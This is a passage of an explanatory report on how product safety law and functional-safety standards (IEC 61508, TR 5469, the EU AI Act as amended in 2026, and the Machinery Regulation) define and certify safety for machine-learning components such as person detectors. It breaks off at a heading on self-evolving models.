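# Defining and certifying safety for machine learning components in regulated products

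## What "safe" means in product regulation, and what changes when a component is learned

Product safety law sets the conditions for selling a machine, a medical device, a car or an aircraft. Usually a company must show, before the first sale, that the product is safe enough for its intended use. The methods for showing this developed around parts whose behavior people designed, so an engineer can explain why each part behaves as it does and an inspector can check the explanation.

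More and more products contain a part that does not fit this picture. A camera system that stops a forklift when someone steps in front of it, or a program that looks for diabetic damage in a photograph of the eye, usually gets its behaviour from machine learning. Developers collect examples, and an algorithm adjusts a model (often a neural network) until its outputs match the examples well. No programmer specified what such a learned component should do in each situation, and it gives some wrong outputs even when nothing in it has broken. Engineers, regulators and standards committees disagree about what "safe" should mean for such a component, and about whether tests, proofs or audits can show that it is safe.

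### Harm, hazard and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write international standards. Their joint guide for drafting safety standards, *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare death and a frequent bruise can both matter in an assessment.

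*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, illustrates the terms with a washing machine. The rotating drum and the water are hazards, but they hurt nobody until someone opens the door while the machine is running. The result can range from a wet floor to crushed fingers. Guide 51 splits the probability of harm into the person's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A door lock therefore lowers the risk without changing the hazard, since the drum turns as fast as before. Locks sometimes fail, and the risk that remains with the lock in place is the residual risk.

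The guide also ranks the ways of reducing risk. Designers should first try to remove the hazard by changing the design, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. The order is based on the fact that a property built into the product tends to last, while guards can fail and people ignore instructions.

### Three definitions of safety

The main definitions of safety all allow some risk. Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". An earlier edition, ISO/IEC (1990), had "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and IEC's vocabulary still has an entry that reads "freedom from unacceptable risk". Many engineers know the definition in IEC 61508, the basic standard for electronic safety systems, in that older form. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that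 people would judge unacceptable in the given context by prevailing moral standards.

"Intolerable", "unacceptable" and "unreasonable" risk differ little in substance. Guide 51 treats tolerable and acceptable risk as synonyms, and ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk in terms of unacceptable risk. All three definitions require somebody to decide how much risk is too much. In Guide 51, the tolerable level is what people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", and it can also depend on what is technically achievable, the product's purpose and cost. A note in *safety* (2023), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary Electropedia, advises defining intolerable risk case by case.

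Industries use several rules to set the level of acceptable risk. One is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Another, developed by French railway engineers, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. A third compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group. These rules can give different levels for the same product, and Guide 51 calls for revisiting the level when better technology becomes affordable.

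For much of product safety, this open threshold causes little trouble because a standards committee settles it implicitly. For example, a standard for machine guards can set the width of a gap so that fingers cannot reach the blade. That width reflects the committee's view of tolerable risk, and nobody has to state the risk as a number of injuries. But when a component has a measured error rate, such as a camera system that misses some fraction of the people in front of it, someone must write down what rate is tolerable.

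### How a product reaches the EU market

For most product types, European Union lawmakers begin by writing a short legal text of essential requirements, which state goals and leave out technical detail. EU machinery law, for example, requires makers to design control systems so that a fault does not lead to a hazardous situation, but it does not prescribe a circuit or a programming language.

The detail comes from harmonised standards. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to draft them, assesses the result and publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity is the main reason makers follow standards that are formally voluntary. A maker may take another route, but must then show directly that the product meets the essential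 requirements. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot create the presumption. This matters for learned components because much of what standards bodies have published about them so far is guidance.

The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the product meets the requirements. For many products, the maker does this alone by assessing the risks, running tests and compiling a technical file. For types that lawmakers consider riskier, an independent organisation designated by a member state, called a notified body, must examine the design or the maker's quality system. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the maker's own statement that the product complies, and a government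 office may not have examined the product by then.

National authorities check products already on sale through market surveillance. They can demand the technical file and order a maker to correct, withdraw or recall a product. For cars and aircraft, by contrast, an authority approves the design before sale. The EU's AI Act adds its own definition of a safety component and its own requirements to the general procedure.

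### Functional safety

Functional safety is the discipline that applies when a product relies on electronics to keep people from harm. Lundteigen defines it as the safety that active systems achieve by responding to hazardous situations. For example, a sensor that detects rising pressure and a controller that shuts the valve together perform a safety function. The general standard is IEC 61508, first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. Many industries have their own versions, such as ISO 26262 for cars.

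IEC 61508 divides failures into two groups and treats them differently. Random hardware failures come from wear and chance defects. Engineers cannot predict when a particular relay will stick, but they can use records from many identical relays to calculate a failure rate and work with that. Systematic failures have a definite cause in the design, manufacturing or operating procedures, and can be eliminated only by changing that cause. All software faults belong to this second group because code does not wear out. A software fault is present from the start and causes a failure every time its triggering conditions occur.

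The standard limits random failures through four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with its own range of tolerable failure. The risk assessment determines which level a safety function needs. For functions needed less than once a year, the measure is the average probability of failing when called on. For functions in frequent or continuous use, it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
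|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A shutdown function with a failure probability of 0.005 per demand falls in the SIL 2 band and fails, on average, once in 200 demands. If a dangerous pressure rise happens once a year, the function cuts accidents from that cause to about one every 200 years.

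The standard sets no such number for systematic failures. It prescribes how people should work, with tables that grade techniques from mandatory down to "not recommended" and become stricter as the level rises. It highly recommends strongly typed programming languages, which let the compiler catch many mistakes, at every level. It highly recommends automated checks for error-prone language features only at SIL 3 and above. Usually nobody measures whether the finished program fails less than once in ten million hours. A SIL 3 label on software indicates how strictly people specified, wrote and checked it, on the assumption that enough discipline leaves few enough faults.

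This arrangement was itself a response to a distrusted technology. Lundteigen recounts that in the 1980s many safety engineers objected to replacing relays with programmable controllers. They argued that software was less transparent and harder to verify, that its faults could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered them, that it was too easy for anyone to modify, and that good development methods did not yet exist. Neural networks now face similar objections. The difference is that software engineers could eventually give inspectors an explicit specification and code to compare with it.

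### What IEC 61508 advises about artificial intelligence

The 2010 edition covers artificial intelligence in one row of a table of software design techniques. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that it is graded "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, because AI may make it harder to achieve correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a testable design. *AI at work* (2021) reports that at SIL 1 the standard neither recommends AI nor advises against it.

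This row advises against AI but does not ban it, though people often read it as a ban. Lundteigen writes that the edition "does not permit" AI, but elsewhere she explains "not recommended" as strong advice against a technique, which a maker who uses it anyway should justify. The row also covers less than people often assume. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) points out that it concerns AI that corrects faults in a control system, and it stands next to a row on systems that reconfigure themselves while running. An accompanying guidance part describes AI as a very efficient support for predicting and correcting faults. The drafters worked before neural networks became the main method of image recognition, so they are very unlikely to have had person detectors in mind, but their reasons apply better to person detectors than to the systems they were writing about.

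In 2024 ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, that sorts AI technology into three classes. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. One product can span several classes. For example, the software library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network more likely belongs to Class II or III.

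Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), its summary of the general part, lists a clarification about artificial intelligence among the changes but refers readers elsewhere for guidance. A 2025 draft of that part, which the British standards body BSI opened for comment, covers Class I, and covers Class II when combined with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not name Class III as covered. IEC's list of changes to the software part has no entry on artificial intelligence, so it is unclear what will happen to the 2010 row. The new edition seems likely to allow some learned components, with most of the requirements in TS 22440. The volume of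 that specification with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, was still a draft in April 2026.

### Why a learned component fits neither category

The approach to systematic failures starts from a specification, but a learned component does not have a complete one. TR 5469 observes that the training data takes its place. For example, "detect every pedestrian" leaves unclear how to treat a person in a wheelchair or a child half hidden behind a pallet. Developers can add examples of both to the training data, but an inspector still has no list of requirements to check the network against one by one. Existing standards for person-detecting sensors offer a partial specification. They define detection through a number of pixels or measurements that must return a value within a tolerance, regardless of the software used. This specifies the sensing task but not what a person can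 look like.

Learned components also complicate the question of what counts as a fault. Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same image produces the same miss every time, which makes the miss look systematic. The usual remedy for a systematic fault is to find the cause and correct it, but in a neural network the cause is spread over very many parameters. Retraining on more images of wheelchairs may change the network's behaviour on people carrying ladders, and TR 5469 notes that developers cannot test the effect of such added data separately for each risk. Even a flawless development process produces a network that misses some people. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) concludes that safety requirements with an explicit probability of failure do not fit the current functional safety standards, at least for software.

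The first obstacle to moving the component into the other category, and giving it a failure budget like a relay's, is that the error rates developers measure can be far too high. If a detector misses one person in a hundred, ten people an hour walk in front of the machine, and every miss counts as a dangerous failure, there are 0.1 dangerous failures per hour. That is ten thousand times the upper limit for SIL 1. In practice a camera takes many images of each person, which helps, but less than one might hope, because successive images look alike and the misses cluster.

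Redundancy is similarly difficult with learned components. Adding a second relay greatly reduces risk because two relays rarely stick at the same moment. But a second copy of the same network, given the same image, misses the same person. Designers can train a different network on different data, and TR 5469 recommends such diversity, but they then have to show that the two networks miss different people.

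Engineers can list a relay's failure rate on a data sheet for stated conditions of temperature and load, but a learned detector's error rate depends on the inputs it receives. TR 5469 allows developers to put a statistical bound on the error rate for a given mix of inputs, on the key assumption that the test data sufficiently resemble what the component will encounter in use.

Several people have proposed that makers stop trying to fit machine learning into the scheme of safety integrity levels (SILs). *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that selecting measures by SIL can hardly work for machine learning, and that makers should instead present a structured argument that their chosen measures suffice for the product. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards caused by a system's performance limits when no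 fault is present. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, still describes it as an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical use.

### One detector, three kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a detector missed one in a hundred of the people in its test. That figure doesn't distinguish between three things its maker might be unsure about, and resolving one does little to resolve the others.

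Some of the misses are due to chance. Low sun briefly blinds the camera, or a person in dark clothes stands in deep shadow, and the image does not contain enough information to tell the person from the background. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty. More test images help the maker estimate how often these misses happen but do not make them rarer, though a thermal camera might.

The maker may also know too little about the detector itself, which is epistemic uncertainty. Two misses among 200 people and 200 misses among 20,000 people are both one per cent, but the larger test supports that figure far better. An average can also hide who gets missed. If only two people in the test used wheelchairs, the result shows almost nothing about how well the detector works for wheelchair users, and the detector might miss most of them. More testing does help here, provided the maker thinks to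 include more wheelchair users.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in the test and those in use. Suppose a detector misses 0.5 per cent of people by day and 5.5 per cent at night. If nine in ten people in the test walked past by day and the rest at night, the average miss rate is one per cent. On a night shift, the same detector misses more than one person in twenty, although it has not changed and the test was sound. A larger test with the same proportions would only have made the maker more confident in a figure that does not apply at night. Anyone claiming an error rate therefore needs to state the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as place, weather and speed). They also need to estimate how often each condition will occur.

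Shift can occur long after the sale. TR 5469 gives the examples of changing seasons and a sensor replaced by a variant with slightly different electrical behaviour. It also describes concept drift, a subtler form in which the right answer changes while the inputs stay the same. If a factory speeds up a machine, a worker standing at a previously safe distance is now too close, but a model that learned the old distance will still classify that distance as safe. The maker can retrain the model for the new speed, but the retrained model is a different component from the one in the technical file, so at least part of the assessment must be repeated.

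## The EU AI Act: which components count as safety components and what they must show

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers AI in toys, lifts, medical devices and many other products. Older product laws still govern everything else about these products. The Act's main product obligations apply to "high-risk" systems. A learned component usually counts as high-risk because it is a "safety component" of a product that the older laws already treat as risky. The provider, often the product's maker, must then show that the component meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

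*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of these obligations in July 2026, before they began to apply. It amended the definition of a safety component, revised the assessment procedure and gave product makers another year to prepare.

### Two ways to be a safety component

Under Article 3(14) of the Act, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers property or people's health and safety. The original Act did not define "safety function". The Omnibus added that a component fulfils one where "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people or property.

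The provider decides the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, would have authorities look for it in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The guidelines' examples of safety functions include detecting abnormal behaviour in a machine, predicting when a safety-related part will wear out, triggering a safe stop and supervising another safety system. A camera system that stops a robot when someone walks into its work area clearly qualifies.

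The Omnibus's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) state that the definition was changed because the old one was too unclear for providers to apply and risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the dangers justified. The new sentence probably narrows the law less than this suggests, because the Commission had already interpreted the old definition in almost the same words in its draft.

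The second test matters more for a provider hoping to stay outside the definition, because it does not depend on what the provider says the component is for. The Commission gives the example of a household gas appliance in which a learned component adjusts combustion to save fuel. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the component is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure of the component could produce carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. A system that learns when the family is at home and schedules the heating accordingly does not qualify, because its failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill.

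Whether the component in this example counts as a safety component depends on the rest of the appliance. If a conventional shut-off reliably closes the gas valve whenever the flame burns badly, a failure of the learned component may only leave the house cold. The maker could then argue that the component falls outside the definition. This gives makers a reason to put a well-understood protective device between the learned component and the danger, which seems a reasonable incentive.

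The Omnibus also added exclusions to Article 6. Under paragraph 1a, systems that serve only "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control are not safety components. Under paragraph 1b, however, such a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The exclusion therefore mainly helps providers of systems whose failure would not hurt anyone, such as music recommenders and billing software.

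### Whether a wrong output is a failure

How the second test applies depends on what "failure or malfunctioning" means. An engineer trained in functional safety might say that a neural network has not failed when it misses a person in deep shadow, because nothing broke and it computed the output its parameters produce. If the law used these terms in this sense, a component with a known miss rate could injure people for years without malfunctioning.

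The Commission takes the opposite view in its draft, where failure or malfunctioning may include incorrect outputs "such as false negatives or false positives", as well as drifting performance, delays and misclassifications that lead to hazardous control decisions. A person detector gives a false negative when it misses a person and a false positive when it reports a person who isn't there. False positives can also be dangerous, for example if they make a vehicle brake hard in fast traffic. The cause of a failure or malfunction can be a fault inside the product or something external, such as an unforeseen input format.

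This reading brings the ordinary statistical errors of a learned component into the definition. That seems right given the purpose of the law, because these errors can injure people even when the network is working as trained. Under the draft, a merely theoretical possibility of failure is not enough, and the failure must endanger someone or something in the context of the particular product. The draft does not specify how likely the failure has to be.

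The draft describes endangerment as "an increase in hazard", which will confuse engineers who use the vocabulary of Guide 51. In the gas example, the hazard is the burning gas, which is the same whether or not the component fails. The failure increases the risk. The examples still make it clear that a component endangers people if it makes or keeps a product unsafe, stops a safeguard from working, or permits an operation that the law is meant to rule out. Harm can include psychological trauma, but not reputational damage or purely financial loss.

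The guidelines are not binding. Their general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Market surveillance authorities will probably start from the guidelines anyway. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so it is unclear whether it will keep the passage on false negatives and false positives. The Commission will at least have to update the definition, because the May draft quotes the old one.

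### The second condition: third-party assessment

Article 6(1) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions, so not every safety component qualifies. First, the system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or must itself be such a product, as some medical software is. Second, the product must be subject to a third-party conformity assessment, which is an examination by someone other than the maker.

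Several product laws give the maker a choice of assessment, so it is not always obvious whether a product "has to" undergo a third-party assessment, as the second condition requires. For certain toys and machines, the maker may assess the product itself if it has followed harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise it must go to a notified body.

The Commission answers yes for the purpose of classification. It argues that lawmakers put these products under closer scrutiny because of the risks they pose, and that a maker cannot decide how risky its product is by choosing a procedure. It also cites the recitals of the 2025 toy safety regulation, which state the same position on toys with AI safety components.

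According to Recital 20 of the Omnibus, a high-risk classification does not take away the maker's choice of assessment procedure, and Article 6(1) does not require every product with a high-risk component to go to a notified body. The maker can therefore still carry out the assessment itself if it meets the strict condition in Article 43, but the component remains subject to all the high-risk obligations.

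A new paragraph, 6(1c), excludes products that need a third-party assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. The Act relies on older product laws to identify risky products, so gaps in those laws carry over. For example, according to the Commission's draft, a smart thermostat is a safety component if its failure could endanger someone's health. But the EU's radio equipment directive, which covers such thermostats, always lets makers assess the safety aspects themselves. If no other listed law applies, the thermostat is probably not high-risk, even if its failure would be dangerous.

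Annex I divides the listed laws into two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts, toys, gas appliances and medical devices. Almost none of the requirements apply directly to products in Section B, which include cars, trains and aircraft, but the rules for those sectors are supposed to adopt equivalent requirements eventually. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Several of the Commission's examples of safety components are therefore not directly subject to the requirements. The last column of the table assumes that the product meets the third-party condition.

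| Component | Intended purpose | Safety component? | Where the requirements come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near | Preventing injury | Yes, by its function | Machinery law |
| System that monitors gas concentrations and orders a shutdown | Preventing an explosion | Yes, by its function | AI Act |
| Control of lift doors | Efficient operation | Yes, if a failure could injure someone | AI Act |
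| Combustion control in a gas appliance | Saving fuel | Yes, if a failure could cause poisoning, explosion or fire | AI Act |
| Lane assistance in a car | Making driving more pleasant | Yes, if a failure could cause a collision | Vehicle law |
| Heating scheduler | Comfort and lower bills | No | – |
| Music recommender in a toy | Entertainment | No | – |

### Acceptable risk and probabilistic thresholds

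Articles 9, 10 and 15 contain most of what a provider must show about a component's performance. Article 9, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, requires a risk management system that covers the component's whole life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. The provider must also evaluate further risks that appear in data from products in use. The measures follow the order of priority in Guide 51, with user training added to the last step where appropriate.

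After these measures, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgment, but the provider makes it first because it runs the risk management system. A notified body or a market surveillance authority may disagree later.

Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. This limit excludes few errors, because a provider who can't correct an error can often reduce the risk it creates. If a camera misses objects in deep shadow, for example, the provider can often add a second type of sensor or restrict the product's use to well-lit places. The requirement that the overall residual risk be acceptable is also a reason against reading paragraph 3 as an exemption for all errors that are hard to correct.

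Before selling the system, the provider must test it "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A metric is a quantity the provider measures, such as the share of people the system fails to detect. The threshold is the value the result must meet.

"Prior defined" means that the provider must set the pass mark before seeing the results. Otherwise a provider whose detector missed 2 per cent of people could then set the limit at 2.5 per cent. "Probabilistic" matters even more for learned components, because it means that the law does not require a system that never errs. Unlike IEC 61508, which sets no failure rate for software faults, the AI Act explicitly allows a provider to argue from a measured rate.

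Article 9 does not specify how strong the statistical evidence must be. Suppose the maker of the gas appliance decides that the learned component may choose a dangerous fuel mixture in at most one of 10,000 burner starts. The maker runs 10,000 independent test starts, typical of real use, and sees no dangerous mixture. A component with a true rate exactly at the limit would get through this test without a failure about 37 per cent of the time, and one with twice that rate would do so about 14 per cent of the time. If the maker runs 30,000 starts without a failure, the first figure falls to 5 per cent. Article 9 does not specify which of these tests would be enough, or require the provider to state a confidence level (how often the procedure would give a correct bound if someone repeated the test many times). It also does not require a random sample of test cases, although one proposal for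 certifying AI systems would make that the central requirement.

### Data and declared accuracy

A test result also depends on the test data. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and must reflect the place and circumstances of use as far as the intended purpose requires. The provider must also write down the assumptions behind the data and look for gaps that would prevent compliance.

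These rules address distribution shift that a provider can foresee. Daytime images alone would not be representative for a person detector that will be used at night. The provider should also have checked that the images include wheelchair users. Article 9 further requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

But "sufficiently" has no numerical meaning here either, and the article allows a combination of data sets to meet the criteria when no single set does, which may be too lenient. This is sensible for training, where images from several sources can fill each other's gaps, but it is a weaker rule for testing. If all the night images are in the training set, the combined data may look representative even though the test only measures performance by day. A careful notified body would want the test set to be representative by itself.

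Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance in these respects throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. Recital 74 adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The requirement is still vague, and *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, the appliedAI Institute's engineering guide to the article, notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms.

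The state of the art is defined relative to other systems, so even the best available system may be too dangerous. If the best person detectors missed one person in a hundred, a new detector with the same miss rate would match the state of the art but could still be unacceptable as the only protection for people in front of a heavy machine. Under Article 9, the provider would then have to reduce the remaining risk by other means, perhaps with a fence or a lower speed.

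The duty to declare accuracy is one of the more useful parts of the Act because it gives the buyer an error rate, but its value depends on the metric. Suppose a test contains 1,000 images and ten show a person. A detector that always reports an empty scene is right 990 times, so its accuracy is 99 per cent even though it misses everybody. A buyer needs to know the share of people missed, the false alarm rate, and the test conditions. Article 15 requires the "relevant" metrics, which should rule out the worst choices, but the provider proposes which metrics are relevant. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods that would make such figures comparable.

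Under the article, providers may also achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. The article includes no method for showing that a learned backup fails on different inputs from the main component. If a component keeps learning after the sale, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which the component learns from its own biased outputs.

### Who checks the evidence

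Under Article 43(3), as amended by the Omnibus, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the law that governs the product. The maker of a lift or a gas appliance would have followed this procedure anyway, and the AI Act's requirements become part of it. The assessment also covers the provider's quality management system, meaning its written procedures for activities such as design, testing and data handling.

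Under Annex VII of the Act, which Article 43 refers to, a notified body that takes part in an assessment can examine the training and test data where relevant, ask for more evidence and demand further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model. These powers partly make up for the vagueness of the articles, because an experienced examiner can ask how many night images were in the test set even though no article requires a particular number.

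They also require examiners who understand machine learning. The Omnibus introduced a list of codes that describe what a notified body is competent to assess, with separate entries for systems that process images and video, signals and audio, text, or structured data. Bodies already approved under a product law may assess high-risk AI for eighteen months from July 2026, if the authorities have checked that these bodies meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The obligations for products begin about six months later, so the supply of qualified examiners will depend on how quickly national authorities handle the applications.

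A maker may assess a high-risk component without a notified body only if the product law offers that option and the maker has applied harmonised standards for both that law and the AI Act. The standards must cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data and accuracy. Common specifications, which the Commission can adopt where standards are missing, are also accepted. In December 2026 no maker could meet this condition with harmonised standards, because the committees had not finished most of them.

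### Unfinished standards and new deadlines

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the history of the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first of the requested standards appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

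That first standard is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. The Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, so a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Those requirements concern how the provider organises its work, and IEC 61508 takes much the same approach to software. A company can have excellent procedures for testing a person detector and still sell one that misses too many people.

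A second standard, the draft prEN 18228, deals more directly with acceptable risk. According to the German electrical engineering association VDE, providers will have to set criteria for when they consider risks acceptable. The criteria must cover risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, as well as the physical risks addressed in older medical device standards. The draft sets no acceptable levels itself. But it turns the phrase "judged to be acceptable" into a documented procedure, which is an improvement because an examiner can at least compare the provider's decision with its written criteria.

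The standard most directly relevant to error rates is prEN 18229-2, which covers accuracy and robustness. It was among those still in development in October 2026. Like the Act, it has to apply to products with very different hazards, so it is more likely to help providers choose and report metrics than to set a single maximum miss rate for every product.

The missing standards were a main reason for postponing the obligations. The Omnibus also cites late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities, which together would have raised compliance costs too much. More than 110 European businesses also lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from an association of privacy professionals. The report adds that the classification guidelines, due on 2 February 2026, were late.

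The obligations for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as certain biometric systems, now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than before. These dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, makers will have to show compliance with the Act directly, most of them with the help of a notified body.

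A further exemption lets a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a type before the obligations begin keep selling that type without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A detector first sold in July 2028 could stay on the market for years without evidence of acceptable residual risk under the AI Act, although the older product law would still apply. Neither the article nor its recital settles whether retraining a network on new data is a significant change of design. If it is, makers will have a reason not to retrain, even when new data would make the component safer.

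### Who should set the threshold

There are good reasons to keep numbers out of the Act: no single error rate would suit every product, and the people who write standards for gas appliances know much more about burners than the EU's legislators do. Suppose the gas appliance's burner starts twenty times a day and 100,000 such appliances are in use. If one in 10,000 starts produces a dangerous mixture, there are 200 dangerous mixtures every day, which would be intolerable if nothing else protected the household. If an independent shut-off catches all but one in a thousand of them, about one gets through every five days, and whether this is acceptable depends on how often it leads to poisoning or fire. The same error rate would be far stricter than necessary for a toy whose errors only make it roll into the furniture.

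A figure in the Act would also become outdated as person detectors improve. Lawmakers needed about eight months to pass the Omnibus, from proposal in November 2025 to adoption in July 2026, even under an expedited procedure. A sector committee is not always faster, as the history of the AI standards shows, but it can revise one number for one product without an amendment to the Act.

The objection is that providers set their own standard where the sector has no set figure. The provider defines the intended purpose, lists the hazards, chooses the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the residual risk. A company whose detector misses one person in a hundred can set its maximum miss rate at one in fifty before the formal test and then pass. Its competitor might choose one in five hundred for the same kind of machine and pay for a better sensor. Both have formally complied with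 the duty to test against a threshold, but the more careful company has higher costs.

The Act provides some protection against this. A notified body can reject a threshold that does not suit the intended purpose, but without a figure to cite, it has to argue with the company paying for the assessment over words like "appropriate" and "acceptable". Buyers can compare declared accuracy if the metrics and test conditions match. Market surveillance authorities can act against a dangerous product, but usually only after it is on sale and perhaps after somebody has been hurt. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* also regards the Act's general rules as incomplete and argues that further guidance and delegated acts (detailed rules the Commission adopts under powers in the law) will be needed to keep the safeguards effective.

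The objection seems stronger against the standards than against the Act. Committees have long set the gap width for machine guards, and every manufacturer has to follow it or justify a different one. A committee for lifts could similarly set the largest share of people that a learned door sensor may miss, and the size and make-up of the test. The Omnibus could lead to this because it obliges the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together, but it does not oblige the committees to include error rates. Many committee members work for manufacturers, so the limit would still partly reflect what suits the industry, but it would be public and the same for every competitor.

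## An AI braking function on a forklift: machinery law and functional safety

Suppose a company builds a warehouse forklift that brakes automatically when a camera and neural network detect a person in its path. A driver at the controls can also brake. The function exists to prevent injuries, so the network is a safety component in the sense of the AI Act, but the Omnibus took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable requirements. The company must instead comply with machinery law, which in practice means using engineering standards written mostly with relays, light barriers and laser scanners in mind.

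### Third-party assessment under the Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Trucks already on the market by then can stay on sale under the old rules. Type-examination certificates issued under the directive also remain valid until they expire, but they do not cover the regulation's new requirements. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a notified body can give a maker with an old certificate a supplementary certificate covering only AI safety, cybersecurity or both.

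For most machines, including ordinary forklifts, the maker carries out the conformity assessment alone. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. Products in Part A always need a notified body, while those in Part B need one unless the maker has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Four of the six entries in Part A are mechanical products, such as vehicle servicing lifts. The other two cover systems that use machine learning for a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", either as safety components or built into a machine.

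The choice between these two entries depends on who sells the detector. In the Machinery Regulation, unlike the AI Act, a safety component is something a company sells separately. If a sensor company sells the person detector to forklift makers, the sensor company needs the notified body. If the forklift maker develops the detector itself, the notified body examines only that embedded system, and the maker still assesses the mast, the forks and the seat.

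The maker can choose among three procedures. In a type-examination, the notified body examines the design, and the maker then ensures that every truck matches the approved type. Under full quality assurance, the notified body assesses and monitors the maker's quality system. The third procedure, in which the notified body verifies each machine, makes little sense for a forklift in series production.

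Under Article 6, a category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one of four further conditions. Two of these conditions, a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technologies, describe learned components well. *AI at work*, which discusses the Commission's 2021 proposal, reports that the Commission considered the risk particularly high partly because people had little experience with such systems. The paper describes the removal of self-assessment as a step "for the time being". The Commission can move a category from Part A to Part B when the evidence changes.

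### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

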